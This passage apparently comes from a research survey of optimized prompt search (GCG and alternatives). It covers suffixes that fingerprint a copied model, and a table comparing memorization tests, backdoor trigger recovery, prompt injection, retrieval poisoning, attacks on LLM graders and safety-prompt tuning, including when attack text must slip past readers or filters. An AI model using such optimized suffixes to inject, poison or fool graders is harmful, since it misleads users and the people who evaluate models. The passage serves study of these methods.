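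### Identifying a model

An optimized prompt can also serve as a fingerprint. Suppose a developer suspects that an online service is running their open-weight model without permission. They can search for a suffix that makes the model answer a request for a random three-digit number with 314, then send the prompt to the service. A reply of 314 would be evidence that the service is running their model, because a model that picked evenly from 100 to 999 would give that answer only once in 900 tries on average.

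A suffix that also works on other models is useful for jailbreaks but would cause false accusations of copying in this test, so the developer has to check that the suffix fails on other models. The test can also miss a copy if the service has fine-tuned the model or added a system prompt that changes the answer.

### How the requirements differ

The uses differ in how exact the output must be and whether the optimized text can look strange:

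| Use | Output required | Can the text look strange? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization test | The whole passage, exactly | Yes |
| Trigger search | The planted behavior | Yes, though the real trigger may be ordinary words |
| Prompt injection | Usually the start of a reply | Only if no reader or filter catches it |
| Retrieval poisoning | None, only a high rank | Only if no reader or filter catches it |
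| Attack on a grader | A favorable verdict | Only if no reader or filter catches it |
| Safety instruction | Better decisions about when to refuse | Yes, but people can't easily review it |
| Steering | The intended behavior | Yes |
| Fingerprint | A short, exact answer | Only if the service accepts it |

The case for gradient search has weakened most in trigger recovery, where leaked training data can reveal the planted string. In the 2023 challenge, simple evolutionary searches could already produce the target outputs without gradients. Gradients also matter less than one might expect for memorization. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search, the prompts it found were slightly longer, but the differences between kinds of text were the same. For retrieval, Su and colleagues compared gradient-based shortlists with random ones and showed that the gradient's advantage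 depends on the retriever.

Developers who control the model can also give it embeddings directly instead of text. Dherin and colleagues got slightly larger gains by replacing the whole safety instruction with freely adjustable embeddings, which lowered harmful compliance by 3.9 points and unnecessary refusals by 4.0. A text search that also rewarded readability reduced harmful compliance about as much as GCG did, but it was unclear whether it also reduced unnecessary refusals. Akar tried converting adjustable embeddings into text by taking the nearest tokens, but this produced no German answers. Searching over real tokens is therefore still useful when the prompt has to be entered as text.
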